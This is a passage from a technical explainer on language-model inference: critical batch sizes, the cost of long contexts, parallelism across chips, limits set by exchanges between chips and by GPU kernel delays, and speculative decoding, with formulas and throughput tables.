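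The corrections also raise the critical batch size from 870 to about 4,500, because they slow reading more than arithmetic. If decode arithmetic takes 0.3 microseconds per copy instead of 0.5, the critical batch size rises to almost 8,700. So 870 is a poor guide to how many copies an operator should run. The speeds in the table depend much less on the arithmetic time, at least up to 4,500 copies, because reading takes at least as long as arithmetic in that range.

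Measurements suggest that the middle of the table overestimates the number of copies. For Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 on the GB200 rack, with requests of the same size, SemiAnalysis reports 8,980 tokens per second per chip at a serial speed of 64 tokens per second, 1,545 at 103, and 733 at 141. These totals must include input tokens, because 8,980 output tokens per second per chip would mean 647,000 for the rack, close to the limit set by peak specifications. If one ninth of the tokens are output, the rack runs about 1,120 copies at 64 tokens per second, 120 at 103, and 42 at 141, while the corrected formula gives 4,600, 1,080, and 37.

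The formula works well at high speeds but gives four to nine times too many copies at ordinary speeds. One likely reason is that the largest runs in Epoch AI's fit used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the rows with hundreds or thousands of copies extrapolate beyond the data. Epoch AI also fitted one delay and one bandwidth figure to all set-ups, although both probably vary with the model and the chips. The large-batch rows are best read as upper limits.

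### What long contexts cost

Epoch AI applied its corrected model to all of the roughly 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks that NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2025. It required at least 35 tokens per second for each user and, unlike the table above, allowed for speculative decoding. With 8,000 input tokens per request, the fleet could produce 20 billion output tokens per second. With 25,000 it could produce 6 billion, and with 128,000 only 500 million. Between the shortest and longest inputs, output per rack falls from about 420,000 tokens per second to 10,000. If every copy ran at the minimum speed, a rack could run about 12,000 copies with the shortest inputs and 300 with the longest.

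The input became 16 times longer but output fell by a factor of 40, mainly because of the attention arithmetic in prefill. Epoch AI treats every request as new, so the rack has to process all 128,000 tokens before it writes 1,000. That assumption fits a user who uploads a long document and asks one question about it, but not an agent in the middle of a task, whose earlier input the server has usually cached. In the coding-agent sessions that SemiAnalysis has collected for a newer benchmark, the median input is 140,000 tokens. With perfect caching, 99.2 per cent of the median request would already be cached, leaving only about 1,100 tokens for prefill.

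Such a server still has to read the long cache at every step. The next table applies the corrected formula to copies whose input is already in the cache, again for Kimi K2.6 on one GB200 rack and without speculative decoding.

| Input tokens already cached | Copies that fit in memory | Copies at 35 tokens per second | Copies at 100 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 41,000 | 12,000 | 1,200 |
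| 25,000 | 14,000 | 4,000 | 410 |
| 128,000 | 2,800 | 790 | 80 |

At a fixed speed, the number of copies now falls by a factor of 15, in line with the context length. This is much smaller than the factor of 40, but at 100 tokens per second, 1,000 chips can still run only about 1,100 long-context agents, compared with 17,000 short-context copies.

Reading time runs out before memory does at both speeds in the table. Memory becomes the limit when many agents are waiting for tools, because a waiting agent's cache takes up space but doesn't have to be read. The rack can hold 2,800 sessions of 128,000 tokens each but can advance only 790 of them at once at 35 tokens per second, so memory would run out first if agents spent less than about 28 per cent of their time writing.

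A server can also move a waiting agent's cache to the host computer's ordinary memory. The usual connection carries about 64 GB per second, which Singh notes is about 50 times slower than an H100's memory. Bringing back a 4.5 GB cache would take about 70 milliseconds, which is acceptable once per tool call but far too slow for every token.

### Where estimates go wrong

The most common mistake is to use peak specifications, which causes the largest errors on fast chips running few copies. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed small models generating text for a single user on four NVIDIA GPUs. With Qwen-2.5-7B and a short context, the L4 reached 81 per cent of the speed that its bandwidth allows, while the H100, which has 11 times the bandwidth, reached 27 per cent of its own limit.

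Much of the H100's lost time went into launching the many small programs that make up each step. When Chen had the GPU replay a recorded sequence of launches, the H100 became 26 per cent faster and the L4 only 3 per cent. Chen used plain research software and ran one copy at a time, so a well-tuned server should do better. Even so, if bandwidth were the only limit, an eight-GPU B200 server could write 3,047 tokens per second for one GLM-5 user, while the best result SemiAnalysis lists for a conventional serving program on any hardware is 256 tokens per second.

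Estimates that count only the time to read the weights work for short contexts and small batches. Singh calculates that with a single copy of Llama-3-70B, the cache takes as long to read as the weights when the context reaches 427,000 tokens. With 32 copies, this happens at 13,400 tokens per copy, and with 256 copies, at 1,700, which is a few pages of text. Speed measured on short test prompts is therefore a poor guide to how many long-context coding agents the same chips can run.

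Leaving out prefill also inflates the count. At peak specifications, the Kimi K2.6 rack could produce up to 2 million output tokens per second if it ran only decode, but at most about 670,000 with prefill included. The same mistake can go unnoticed when prefill runs on separate chips. In the row with 870 copies, each request takes 1.5 milliseconds of a rack's time for prefill and 10.7 for decode. Separating the two would require about one rack in eight for prefill, and the number of copies per 1,000 chips would drop by the same share.

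Estimates for mixture-of-experts models can be too low or too high, depending on how much of the weights they assume the server reads at each step. For a single copy of GLM-5, the server reads only 21 GB of the 370 GB of weights, so counting all of them would put the B200 server's bandwidth limit at 173 tokens per second instead of 3,047. The opposite mistake is worse when counting copies. At a batch of 100, the server reads nearly all 370 GB at each step, so an estimate that still uses 21 GB overstates the speed of reading the weights almost 18 times, and gives a hundred copies a speed that only one could approach.

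## Speeding up one copy by spreading it over more chips

A copy has to wait at every step while the chips read the model's weights, no matter how small the batch is. An operator can shorten that wait by giving each instance more chips, so that each chip reads a smaller share of the weights, but fewer instances then fit on the same hardware. The gain in speed also shrinks with every added chip, because chips that share a model must exchange results many times per token.

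### Ways to divide a model

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a run of consecutive layers. If four chips each hold 20 layers of an 80-layer model, a token passes through the first chip's layers, then the second's, and so on. Each chip reads only a quarter of the weights, but the chips take turns, so no single copy runs faster. A token takes as long as it would on one chip with room for the whole model, plus the short hops between chips. While the second chip processes one copy's token, the first chip can work on another copy's. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats pipelining as a way to fit large models and raise total throughput.

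Tensor parallelism speeds up one copy by splitting each weight matrix across the chips, so that they all work on the same layer at the same time. With eight chips, each reads an eighth of the matrix and does an eighth of the multiplication. Each chip then has only part of the layer's result, so before the next calculation can start, the chips usually perform an "all-reduce", which adds up the partial results and gives every chip the total.

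When a copy runs on many chips, its speed depends heavily on how the matrices are divided among them. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022), a Google paper led by the same Reiner Pope, compares two layouts. If every matrix is sliced along one side, each chip sends and receives the same amount of data however many chips there are. Adding chips then speeds up reading and arithmetic but not communication, which soon takes up most of the step. Slicing along both sides, into roughly square blocks, makes transfer time inversely proportional to the square root of the number of chips. For a typical model, this layout is better above 16 chips.

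Expert parallelism spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over different chips, sends each token only to the chips that hold its chosen experts, and collects the results. Erdil finds that this needs far less communication than tensor parallelism when there are many chips, because the amount of data depends on how many experts a token uses and hardly at all on the number of chips. The gain for a copy running alone is limited because, if its token uses eight experts in a layer, at most eight chips have an expert to read and the rest wait. A larger batch keeps more chips busy, but the step lasts until the busiest chip has finished, so a few popular experts can slow down every copy.

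The KV cache must also be divided among the chips. They can split it by attention head, but cache-saving designs leave few heads to split. Pope and colleagues instead gave each chip the caches of different copies. On 64 chips with 128 copies, this raised the longest context that Google's PaLM 540B could handle from 660 tokens to 43,000. This method doesn't help a single copy, because its whole cache would sit on one chip. To speed up a single copy with a long history, the operator has to split the history between chips, which adds another exchange to each layer.

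### Steinhardt's rule

*How fast can we perform a forward pass?* (Steinhardt, 2022) works out how speed would trade against the number of copies if only the amount of data limited the exchanges between chips. A batched matrix multiplication has three dimensions: the height of the weight matrix, its width, and the number of copies in the batch. Suppose the chips are fully busy, and the operator cuts each chip's share by a factor of *k* in each dimension.

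- Each chip now holds a block of weights 1/*k* as tall and 1/*k* as wide, so the instance needs *k*² times as many chips.
- The batch is 1/*k* of its former size.
- Each chip does 1/*k*³ of the arithmetic per step but still moves 1/*k*² of the data, since every set of numbers it reads or sends spans only two of the three dimensions. Moving data becomes the bottleneck, and the step gets *k*² times shorter.

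The chips do 1/*k*³ of the work in 1/*k*² of the time, so their utilisation falls to 1/*k*. A fixed set of chips holds 1/*k*² as many instances, each with 1/*k* as many copies:

**k² times the speed leaves 1/k³ of the copies**

The table works this out for 1,000 chips, starting from an invented set-up with 10 chips per instance.

| *k* | Chips per instance | Instances | Batch size | Copies in total | Tokens per second per copy | Total tokens per second |
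|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 216 | 21,600 | 20 | 432,000 |
| 2 | 40 | 25 | 108 | 2,700 | 80 | 216,000 |
| 3 | 90 | 11.1 | 72 | 800 | 180 | 144,000 |

With *k* = 2, each copy runs four times faster, but only an eighth as many copies can run, so total output halves. Keeping all 21,600 copies at the higher speed would require eight times as many chips. With *k* = 3, each copy runs nine times faster, and one copy in 27 remains.

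On these terms, serving a model faster adds fairly little to the cost. Steinhardt estimated that a cluster of A100s, NVIDIA GPUs of the time, could run DeepMind's Chinchilla at about 0.7 milliseconds per token, or 1,400 tokens per second, at ordinary utilisation. This would take roughly 500 to 2,000 GPUs. In his paper, Erdil asks why, if so, nobody serves models anywhere near that fast. The fastest provider using NVIDIA chips in 2024 ran Llama 3 70B, a model the same size as Chinchilla, at about 150 tokens per second.

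Pope and colleagues' measurements on Google's TPU v4 chips allow a rough check of the exchange rate between speed and copies. When they ran 512 copies of PaLM 540B on 64 chips, each copy generated about 11 tokens per second. With 64 copies, each generated about 35. Speed rose by a factor of 3.3 and the number of copies fell by a factor of 8, whereas Steinhardt's rule predicts a fall by a factor of 6 for that speed-up. For PaLM 62B, they also changed the number of chips per instance. On 1,000 chips, their slower set-up would run 64,000 copies at 12.5 tokens per second, and their faster one would run 2,000 copies at 88. That is 7 times the speed with a thirty-second of the copies, whereas the rule predicts about a nineteenth. The fast set-ups for both models also had the advantage of storing each weight in one byte instead of two, so the trade would be worse than these figures suggest if both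 set-ups used the same precision.

### Why more chips stop helping

Steinhardt's post leaves out fixed delays, though he warns that a delay of a few microseconds per layer would eventually become the bottleneck. Erdil's model shows how soon that happens. A standard layer contains four matrix multiplications that must run in sequence, and in a large instance each ends in an exchange between chips. An 80-layer model therefore needs 320 sequential exchanges per token.

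An exchange takes time even if it carries almost no data, because a message has to travel from chip to chip. In the simpler version of the model, the chips pass results around a ring, with about 1 microsecond per hop. If the matrices are cut into square blocks, each exchange involves about √*N* of the instance's *N* chips and takes 2(√*N* − 1) hops. This gives the token-latency equation:

**time per token = 2D(√N − 1) + R ÷ N**

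*R* is the time one chip would need to read all the weights. *D* is the number of layers × exchanges per layer × time per hop. The equation assumes short contexts and a batch no larger than the critical size, so that reading takes at least as long as arithmetic. Adding chips shortens the reading but lengthens the exchanges. Some number of chips is therefore the fastest, even for an operator who doesn't care about cost:

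**fastest instance size = (R ÷ D)^(2/3)**

**shortest time per token = 3 × D^(2/3) × R^(1/3) − 2D**

If *R* is smaller than *D*, a single chip is fastest.

For Llama 3 70B on H100s, *D* is 80 × 4 × 1 microsecond, or 0.32 milliseconds. At two bytes each, the weights take up 141 GB, which one H100 would read in about 43 milliseconds. The fastest instance has 26 chips and takes 4.3 milliseconds per token. The table includes smaller and larger instances. Its last column assumes that every instance runs 295 copies, the H100's critical batch size, and ignores KV caches, so it gives upper limits.

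| Chips per instance | Exchanges (ms) | Reading weights (ms) | Tokens per second per copy | Copies on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 10.7 | 88 | 74,000 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 154 | 37,000 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 218 | 18,000 |
| 26 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 234 | 11,000 |
| 64 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 194 | 4,600 |
| 256 | 9.6 | 0.2 | 102 | 1,200 |

Spreading each copy over 16 chips instead of 8 halves the number of copies and makes each one 42 per cent faster. Going from 16 chips to 26 makes each copy only 7 per cent faster and removes nearly 40 per cent of the remaining copies. Beyond 26 chips per copy, adding more reduces both the speed and the number of copies, and a copy on 256 chips is slower than one on 8.

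In this simple version, a token at the highest speed costs only about three times the lowest possible price. Erdil calls this result unrealistic because the simple version assumes that an exchange takes the same time however much data it carries. In practice, each copy adds data to every exchange. With 100 copies per GPU and a model 10,000 numbers wide, Erdil calculates that the data adds about 16 microseconds to each exchange, or 5 milliseconds over 320 exchanges. This is another reason, besides the KV cache, why each copy runs faster on real servers when the batch shrinks below the critical size.

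### Larger models and faster memory

The equation also predicts how speed changes with model size. For a large model, the shortest time per token is close to 3 × *D*^(2/3) × *R*^(1/3). *R* is proportional to the number of weights. *D* grows with the number of layers, which in dense models (those that use all their weights for every token) has risen roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights. The time per token therefore grows as the number of weights to the power 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2, so a dense model four times as large runs half as fast.

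This inverse-square-root rule fits the data better than its simple derivation would suggest. Erdil reads the best times in Pope and colleagues' results as 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Given the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. For Llama models, if the speed is 400 tokens per second at 8 billion weights, the rule predicts 135 at 70 billion and 56 at 405 billion, close to what the leading providers on NVIDIA hardware offered in 2024. Erdil warns against reading too much into this fit, since several effects that the derivation leaves out seem to cancel.

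The rule also depends on giving a bigger model more chips. The fastest instance uses 11 H100s for Llama 3 8B, 42 for GPT-3 and 79 for PaLM 540B. With the same batch size per instance, a larger model therefore allows fewer copies for a given number of chips, and each copy runs more slowly.

Doubling the memory bandwidth cuts the time per token by only about 21 per cent, because it halves *R* and the time per token depends on the cube root of *R*. Halving the time per hop would cut it by 37 per cent. Storing each weight in half as many bytes has the same effect on *R* as doubling the bandwidth. In Erdil's detailed model, Llama 3 70B speeds up from 83 tokens per second with 16-bit weights to 99 with 8-bit and 122 with 4-bit. Groq's chips have about 24 times the bandwidth of an H100 but were only two to three times faster in 2024, roughly in line with the cube root of 24, which is 2.9.

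The 21 per cent cut assumes the operator picks the best instance size both before and after the upgrade. If the instance stays at 8 chips, where reading still takes most of the time, the same equation gives a 41 per cent cut for Llama 3 70B. Long contexts also make bandwidth more valuable, because the chips must read caches as well as weights.

Newer GPUs have mostly reduced the number of chips needed to reach a given speed. Erdil puts the top speed of Llama 3 70B, with 8-bit weights and no speculative decoding, at 105 tokens per second on 102 V100s, 132 on 32 A100s and 152 on 24 H100s. The H100s, two generations newer than the V100s, run one copy 45 per cent faster with less than a quarter as many chips.

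### What the model gave for H100s in 2025

Erdil's detailed model replaces the 1-microsecond hops with delays taken from NVIDIA's communication software. Each exchange has a base delay of 6.8 microseconds, plus 1.2 microseconds for every further chip in the same server. Launching each calculation takes another 4 microseconds. Within an eight-GPU server, an exchange and a launch take about 13 microseconds in total. At 320 exchanges per token, that adds up to 4.2 milliseconds, which would limit an 80-layer model to about 240 tokens per second even if reading its weights took no time. Spreading the instance over two servers adds about 5 microseconds to each exchange, or 1.6 milliseconds per token.

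The next table compares two kinds of set-up. The fastest runs a single copy per instance, regardless of cost. The economical one is what Erdil expects providers to choose, given how much more customers pay for faster tokens. The figures for both assume speculative decoding with an acceptance rate of 80 per cent.

| Model | Fastest: tokens per second | Chips per instance | Copies on 1,000 chips | Economical: tokens per second | Chips per instance | Copies on 1,000 chips |
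|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 189 | 24 | 42 | 107 | 7 | 19,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 122 | 48 | 21 | 61 | 8 | 7,300 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 | 14 | 71 | 116 | 54 | 4,600 |
| GPT-4 (as outsiders described it) | 106 | 460 | 2 | 61 | 100 | 2,100 |

Speeding up each copy of DeepSeek-V3 from 116 to 215 tokens per second reduces the number of copies from 4,600 to 71, whereas Steinhardt's rule would leave about 1,800. Near the top of the speed range, further speedups reduce the number of copies far more than the rule predicts.

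DeepSeek-V3's fastest set-up uses 14 chips, while its economical one uses 54. The fastest set-up serves a single copy, which reads only a few experts and gains no speed from more chips. The economical set-up serves 247 copies together, which need nearly all the experts, so it is worth spreading the reading over more chips.

These figures are for the H100 and the communication software of the time, and newer chips exceeded them within the year. In 2025 NVIDIA announced that a single server with eight Blackwell GPUs could run DeepSeek-R1, which also has 671 billion weights, at more than 250 tokens per second per user.

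### How quick an exchange could be

Davies and colleagues at NVIDIA Research use nearly the same equation as Erdil but get much higher speeds. To find the limits of the hardware, they assume perfect loading of data and no software overhead. They also assume three exchanges per layer, each taking 0.2 microseconds in a small group of chips and 1.5 microseconds in a group of more than 16. They model a chip that resembles a Blackwell GPU, with 4 TB per second of bandwidth.

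| Model, one copy with 4,000 tokens of context | 8 chips | 32 chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 486 | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 86 | 290 | 776 |

Erdil's maximum for the 405B model was 122 tokens per second, and that included speculative decoding, which Davies and colleagues leave out. A somewhat better chip cannot account for the sixfold difference, which comes mostly from the different times the two analyses assume for an exchange between chips. When exchanges are quick, speed keeps rising as chips are added. Using 16 times as many chips makes the 405B model nine times faster and the 70B model, which has less data to read, a little over four times faster. Davies and colleagues conclude that exchanges have to take about 1 microsecond, or the extra bandwidth is wasted. Even under their assumptions, no system of up to 128 chips with this kind of memory reaches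 1,000 tokens per second on the largest models at long contexts.

Their results also show that a dense model gains little speed from running only one copy. For Llama 3 70B on 128 chips, lowering each copy's speed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second lets the system produce nearly 30 times as much text per watt. An operator who wants very fast copies of such a model should add chips but still run a few dozen copies on each instance. In a mixture-of-experts model, additional copies use additional experts, so the first few slow each copy more than they would in a dense model.

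### The gap on 2026 hardware

Real systems run far below the bandwidth limit. For one copy of GLM-5 with 4-bit weights on an eight-GPU B200 server, that limit is 3,047 tokens per second, or one token every 0.33 milliseconds. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, a SemiAnalysis article by Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), reports that the best conventional result with 8,000 input tokens was 181 tokens per second, or one every 5.5 milliseconds. With 8-bit weights, the best was 114 tokens per second. The faster result used a form of speculative decoding and came from a GB300 NVL72, a newer rack-scale system with far more bandwidth than the B200 server. Reading the weights therefore takes at most about 6 per cent of the time, so memory bandwidth is not what limits these systems.

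Shan and colleagues attribute the gap to the way GPUs run a model. A step consists of many small programs, called kernels, and each has to start up, wait for the previous kernel's results, and write its own results to memory for the next. Each generation of GPUs has two to three times the memory bandwidth of the last, but the delay before the first byte arrives has not improved. These fixed delays are small compared with the useful work when many copies run in a batch, but LMSYS's *Chasing the Batch-1 Floor* (2026) explains that a copy running alone cannot share them with other copies.

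Replaying a recorded sequence of kernel launches, as Chen did, removes only part of the delay. *ForgeMegakernel* (2026) explains that each kernel must still finish before the next can make progress, and that a decode step contains several hundred kernels.

In *Understanding GPU Megakernels*, Qiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured these pauses on an H100 running a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Even with replay, the whole GPU sat idle for about 1 microsecond between kernels. The step had 80 such boundaries, so the pauses added 50 to 100 microseconds to a step of roughly 1.2 milliseconds. They shortened the step by about 160 microseconds by letting each kernel start up and load its weights before the previous one had finished.

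A more radical fix is to merge the whole step into one "megakernel". Hazy Research's *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (2025) reports using 78 per cent of an H100's bandwidth with this method, so a single chip running a small model can come fairly close to its limit. But Qiang and colleagues found that this megakernel lacked some of the synchronisation needed to guarantee that one part of the GPU reads another part's latest results. In a separate test, the same signalling method did return out-of-date data. With the missing synchronisation added, the megakernel was slower than separate kernels with early starts. Merging kernels removes the delays between them but adds delays for signalling that a result is ready, which took up to 17 microseconds when the memory was busy.

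If a GLM-5 step has only several hundred kernels, pauses of a microsecond would add up to less than a millisecond, which is too little to explain the whole gap. Exchanges between chips probably account for more of it. Erdil's formula gives 9 microseconds for an exchange within one server, so the 320 exchanges of an 80-layer model would take 2.9 milliseconds, and launches would add another 1.3. This is only a rough guide, because GLM-5 has its own layout and newer chips have quicker links. But the total of 4.2 milliseconds is of the same order as the observed 5.5 milliseconds and the 5 milliseconds that Epoch AI fitted to the Kimi benchmarks. Removing delays has also worked in practice. TileRT, a serving program that keeps one continuous program running on the GPUs, nearly doubled the conventional speed with eight B200s.

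For an operator with conventional software, adding chips to an instance is therefore a poor way to speed up a single copy of a model like GLM-5. If a token takes 5.5 milliseconds, of which reading the weights takes 0.33 milliseconds, doubling the number of chips per instance saves at most 0.17 milliseconds, or 3 per cent, and halves the number of instances.

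## Speculative decoding

Adding chips does little to speed up a copy of the model that spends most of each step on fixed delays. Speculative decoding instead produces several tokens per step, which share one reading of the weights and one set of delays. A drafter guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass. Because the guesses are already available, the chips can process them in parallel, as in prefill.

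### The algorithm

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, set out the standard method. Each round has four stages:

1. The drafter writes *k* tokens one after another and records the probability *q* that it gave to each.
2. The main model runs once over all *k* drafted tokens. This produces its own probabilities for every drafted position, and for the position after the last one.
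3. The server goes through the draft in order and accepts each token with probability min(1, *p*/*q*), where *p* is the main model's probability for that token.
4. At the first rejection, the server discards the rest of the draft, which followed from a token no longer in the text. It draws a replacement from an adjusted distribution: *p* − *q* for every token where that is positive, scaled to add up to one. If the whole draft passes, it draws one extra token from the main model's probabilities for the next position.

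A round therefore yields between 1 and *k* + 1 tokens.

An example with two tokens, A and B, shows why the drafter doesn't change how often each token appears. Suppose the main model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, while the drafter gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. The drafter proposes A too often, so the server accepts A with probability 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and A comes out 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 of the time. The server accepts every B, which adds another 0.2. In the remaining 0.2 of cases, the server rejects an A and must replace it. It draws replacements only from tokens to which the main model gives a higher probability than the drafter does. B is the only such token, so the replacement is always B, which brings B's total to 0.4. Both totals match the main model's probabilities. If the server had drawn replacements from the main model's ordinary probabilities, A would have come out 72 per cent of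 the time.

The same reasoning works for any vocabulary. A token is drafted and accepted with probability min(*p*, *q*), and replacements supply the missing *p* − min(*p*, *q*), which brings its total probability to *p*. The output distribution is therefore the same even with a poor drafter, though a poor drafter can waste time.

Real servers produce slightly different text when speculation is switched on. In *Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report differences even when the model always chose its most likely token. But they saw similar differences when they changed only the batch size, and they attribute both effects to rounding and the order in which GPUs add numbers.

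### Tokens per step

The acceptance rate, α, is the chance that the main model accepts a drafted token. In the two-token example it is 0.6 + 0.2, or 0.8. If every drafted token has the same chance, the first passes with probability α, the first two with α², and so on. Adding the one token that the main model always supplies gives

**tokens per step = 1 + α + α² + … + αᵏ = (1 − αᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − α)**

With α = 0.8 and four drafted tokens, this comes to 3.36. Erdil uses (1 − αᵏ) ÷ (1 − α), which gives 2.95. The difference of 0.41 is 0.8⁴, the chance that the main model accepts all four drafted tokens. When it does, Leviathan and colleagues' method yields a fifth token, but Erdil's version stops at four. The fifth token requires the main model to process one more position, which takes almost no extra time when the arithmetic units are idle. Without this extra token, drafting a single token would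 never help, because each round would still yield only one.

Longer drafts bring diminishing returns because a drafted token is kept only if all the earlier ones are accepted. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, each step yields at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 tokens on average, however long the draft is.

### The best draft length

Drafting also takes time. If one run of the drafter takes a fraction *c* of the time of one run of the main model, then

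**speed-up = (1 − αᵏ⁺¹) ÷ ((1 − α) × (1 + kc))**

The table uses an acceptance rate of 0.8 and a drafter that takes a tenth as long as the main model. The last column is the number of positions the main model processes, *k* + 1, divided by the number of tokens it yields. It excludes the drafter's arithmetic.

| Drafted tokens | Tokens per step | Speed-up | Main-model arithmetic per output token |
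|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.64 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 2.44 | 2.03 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 3.36 | 2.40 | 1.49 |
| 6 | 3.95 | 2.47 | 1.77 |
| 8 | 4.33 | 2.40 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 4.57 | 2.29 | 2.41 |

Six drafted tokens give the highest speed, but four are nearly as fast and need less arithmetic.

A more accurate drafter can be a worse choice if it is slower. Leviathan and colleagues sped up English-to-German translation by T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion weights. A drafter with 77 million weights had an acceptance rate of 0.75 and made translation 3.4 times faster. One with 800 million weights had an acceptance rate of 0.82 but made it only 1.7 times faster. Liu and colleagues found the same effect on maths problems. Llama-3-70B accepted 75 per cent of its drafter's tokens and Qwen3-8B accepted 81 per cent, but Qwen3-8B gained much less speed. Its drafter took about 37.5 per cent as long as the main model,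 compared with 12.5 per cent for Llama-3-70B's drafter. If the acceptance percentages are the chances of accepting each token in turn, the formula gives speed-ups with three drafted tokens of 1.4 for Qwen3-8B and 2.0 for Llama-3-70B.

### What drafting costs in copies

The speed-up formula assumes that the main model can check several tokens in the time it takes to write one. This holds while reading memory takes longer than the arithmetic, but fails near the critical batch size, which is about 295 copies for Llama-3.1-8B on one H100 with short contexts. A server that drafts four tokens processes five positions per copy, so 59 copies require as much arithmetic as 295 copies without drafting.

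The next table applies this to the same chip. It assumes an acceptance rate of 0.8 and ignores drafting time, KV caches and fixed delays.

| Copies on one H100 | Tokens per second per copy, no drafting | Drafting one token | Drafting four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 208 | 375 | 700 |
| 59 | 208 | 375 | 700 |
| 100 | 208 | 375 | 413 |
| 150 | 208 | 369 | 275 |
| 200 | 208 | 277 | 207 |
| 295 | 208 | 188 | 140 |

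With 59 copies or fewer, drafting four tokens makes every copy 3.4 times faster without reducing the number of copies. With 295 copies, drafting four tokens makes each step five times longer but yields only 3.36 tokens per copy, so every copy slows down and the chip's total output falls by a third. Above about 110 copies, drafting one token works better than drafting four, and near 295 it is better not to draft at all.

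On a real rack, drafting also spreads the fixed delays over more tokens. The corrected formula for Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack gives each of 64 copies 131 tokens per second without drafting. If each copy drafts four tokens, the rack reads nearly all the experts, and the step lengthens from 7.6 to about 8 milliseconds. At 3.36 tokens per step, each copy then produces 420 tokens per second, before counting drafting time. If drafting takes 12 to 20 per cent of the total time, as Liu and colleagues measured for one common type of drafter serving a single copy, the speed falls to about 340 to 370 tokens per second.

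Erdil models speculative decoding on H100s, with Llama 3 8B as the drafter for two larger models and an acceptance rate of 0.8. At a fixed cost per token, speed rises by 66 per cent for Llama 3 70B and doubles for Llama 3.1 405B. Each chip's total output stays the same at that fixed cost, so about 60 per cent of the parallel copies remain for the 70B model and 50 per cent for the 405B model. Under Steinhardt's rule for spreading a model over more chips, doubling the speed would leave only 35 per cent of the copies.

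The operator can also split the gain between speed and output. In the set-ups Erdil expects providers to choose, drafting raises the 405B model's speed from 35 to 71 tokens per second and reduces the number of copies on 1,000 chips from about 2,600 to 1,100. For the 70B model, speed rises from 69 to 95 tokens per second and the number of copies falls from 16,000 to 12,000.

Epoch AI estimates that the best current methods triple decode throughput at a fixed batch size, but raise total throughput only by a factor of 1.6 to 2 because drafting doesn't speed up prefill. By Amdahl's law, decode would have taken 56 to 75 per cent of the original time. The tripling applies only while memory bandwidth limits decode.

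Drafters also take up memory, which matters when long contexts fill it. *Resource-Efficient Speculative Decoding for Long-Context LLM Serving* (2026) points out that the server must hold the drafter's weights and KV cache as well as the main model's. Liu and colleagues found that adding a single drafting layer enlarges the cache by only 1 to 3 per cent. But a separate drafter with 0.6 billion weights raises Qwen3-8B's cache from 144 to 256 KiB per token. Where cache space limits the number of parallel copies, that drafter would cut their number by more than 40 per cent.

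### Kinds of drafter

The simplest drafters don't use a neural network. An n-gram drafter looks for an earlier place in the text where the last few words also occurred, and proposes whatever came next. This takes almost no compute and works well when the model repeats itself or its input.

Multi-token prediction (MTP) heads are small extra layers that developers train together with the main model. They take its internal state as input and predict tokens beyond the next one. Some published models include only one head, which the server has to use repeatedly to draft more than one token. With GLM-4.5-Air on science questions, Liu and colleagues measured acceptance rates of 92 per cent for the first drafted token, 68 per cent for the second and 38 per cent for the third.

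EAGLE-3, another widely used design, also drafts from the main model's internal state, but developers add and train it after the main model is trained. *When Hidden States Drift* (2026) finds that both kinds lose accuracy further into the draft, and argues that the internal state is a summary suited to predicting the next token. Giving the drafter access to the main model's KV cache improved its later guesses but hardly raised overall speed.

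Block drafters propose a block of tokens in one pass. *DFlash* (2026) uses a small diffusion model for this, so drafting time doesn't grow with every extra token as it does for EAGLE-3. The main model still has to check the whole block. *Only Accepted Tokens Count* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) tested block drafters that make the main model check 7 or 16 tokens per copy at every step, and the serving program used in the tests could not shorten the block.

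Some servers check a branching tree of alternative continuations. Liu and colleagues compared a tree of 21 drafted tokens with a chain of three on Qwen3-8B. For a copy running alone, the tree raised the speed-up from 1.65 times to 1.85 times. But the main model accepted fewer than 10 per cent of the tree's tokens, and by a batch size of 64 the tree was slower than no drafting.

An operator can also give the drafter its own GPUs. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes a drafter that prepares the next round while the main model checks the current one. It made Llama 3.1 70B almost five times faster than plain decoding on average, and about 30 per cent faster than the strongest ordinary drafting methods. Chips per copy should include the drafter's GPUs, since they could otherwise run more copies of the main model.

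### Speed-ups at larger batch sizes

The speed-up from speculative decoding shrinks as batches grow in most tests on dense models with short contexts. Liu and colleagues measured this on H100s with vLLM. *XPress* (2026) adds a refinement stage to DFlash and compares the two drafters in the same program. *AgentSpec* (2026) tests EAGLE-3 on agents that generate code.

| Test | Drafter and text | Smallest batch | Largest batch |
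|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | EAGLE with Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 1.73 at 1 | 1.21 at 128 |
| Liu and colleagues | EAGLE with Llama-3-70B, chat | 1.96 at 1 | 1.72 at 32 |
| *XPress* | DFlash, maths | 4.1 at 4 | 2.0 at 32 |
| *XPress* | XPress, maths | 6.0 at 4 | 2.8 at 32 |
| *AgentSpec* | EAGLE-3, agents writing code | over 2.5 at 1 | below 1 above 32 |

The number of parallel copies at which speculative decoding stops helping varies between tests. EAGLE still helped with 128 copies in one test, while EAGLE-3 slowed the server down beyond 32 in another. The tests used different models, drafters and texts, so an operator can't apply the break-even point from one system to another.

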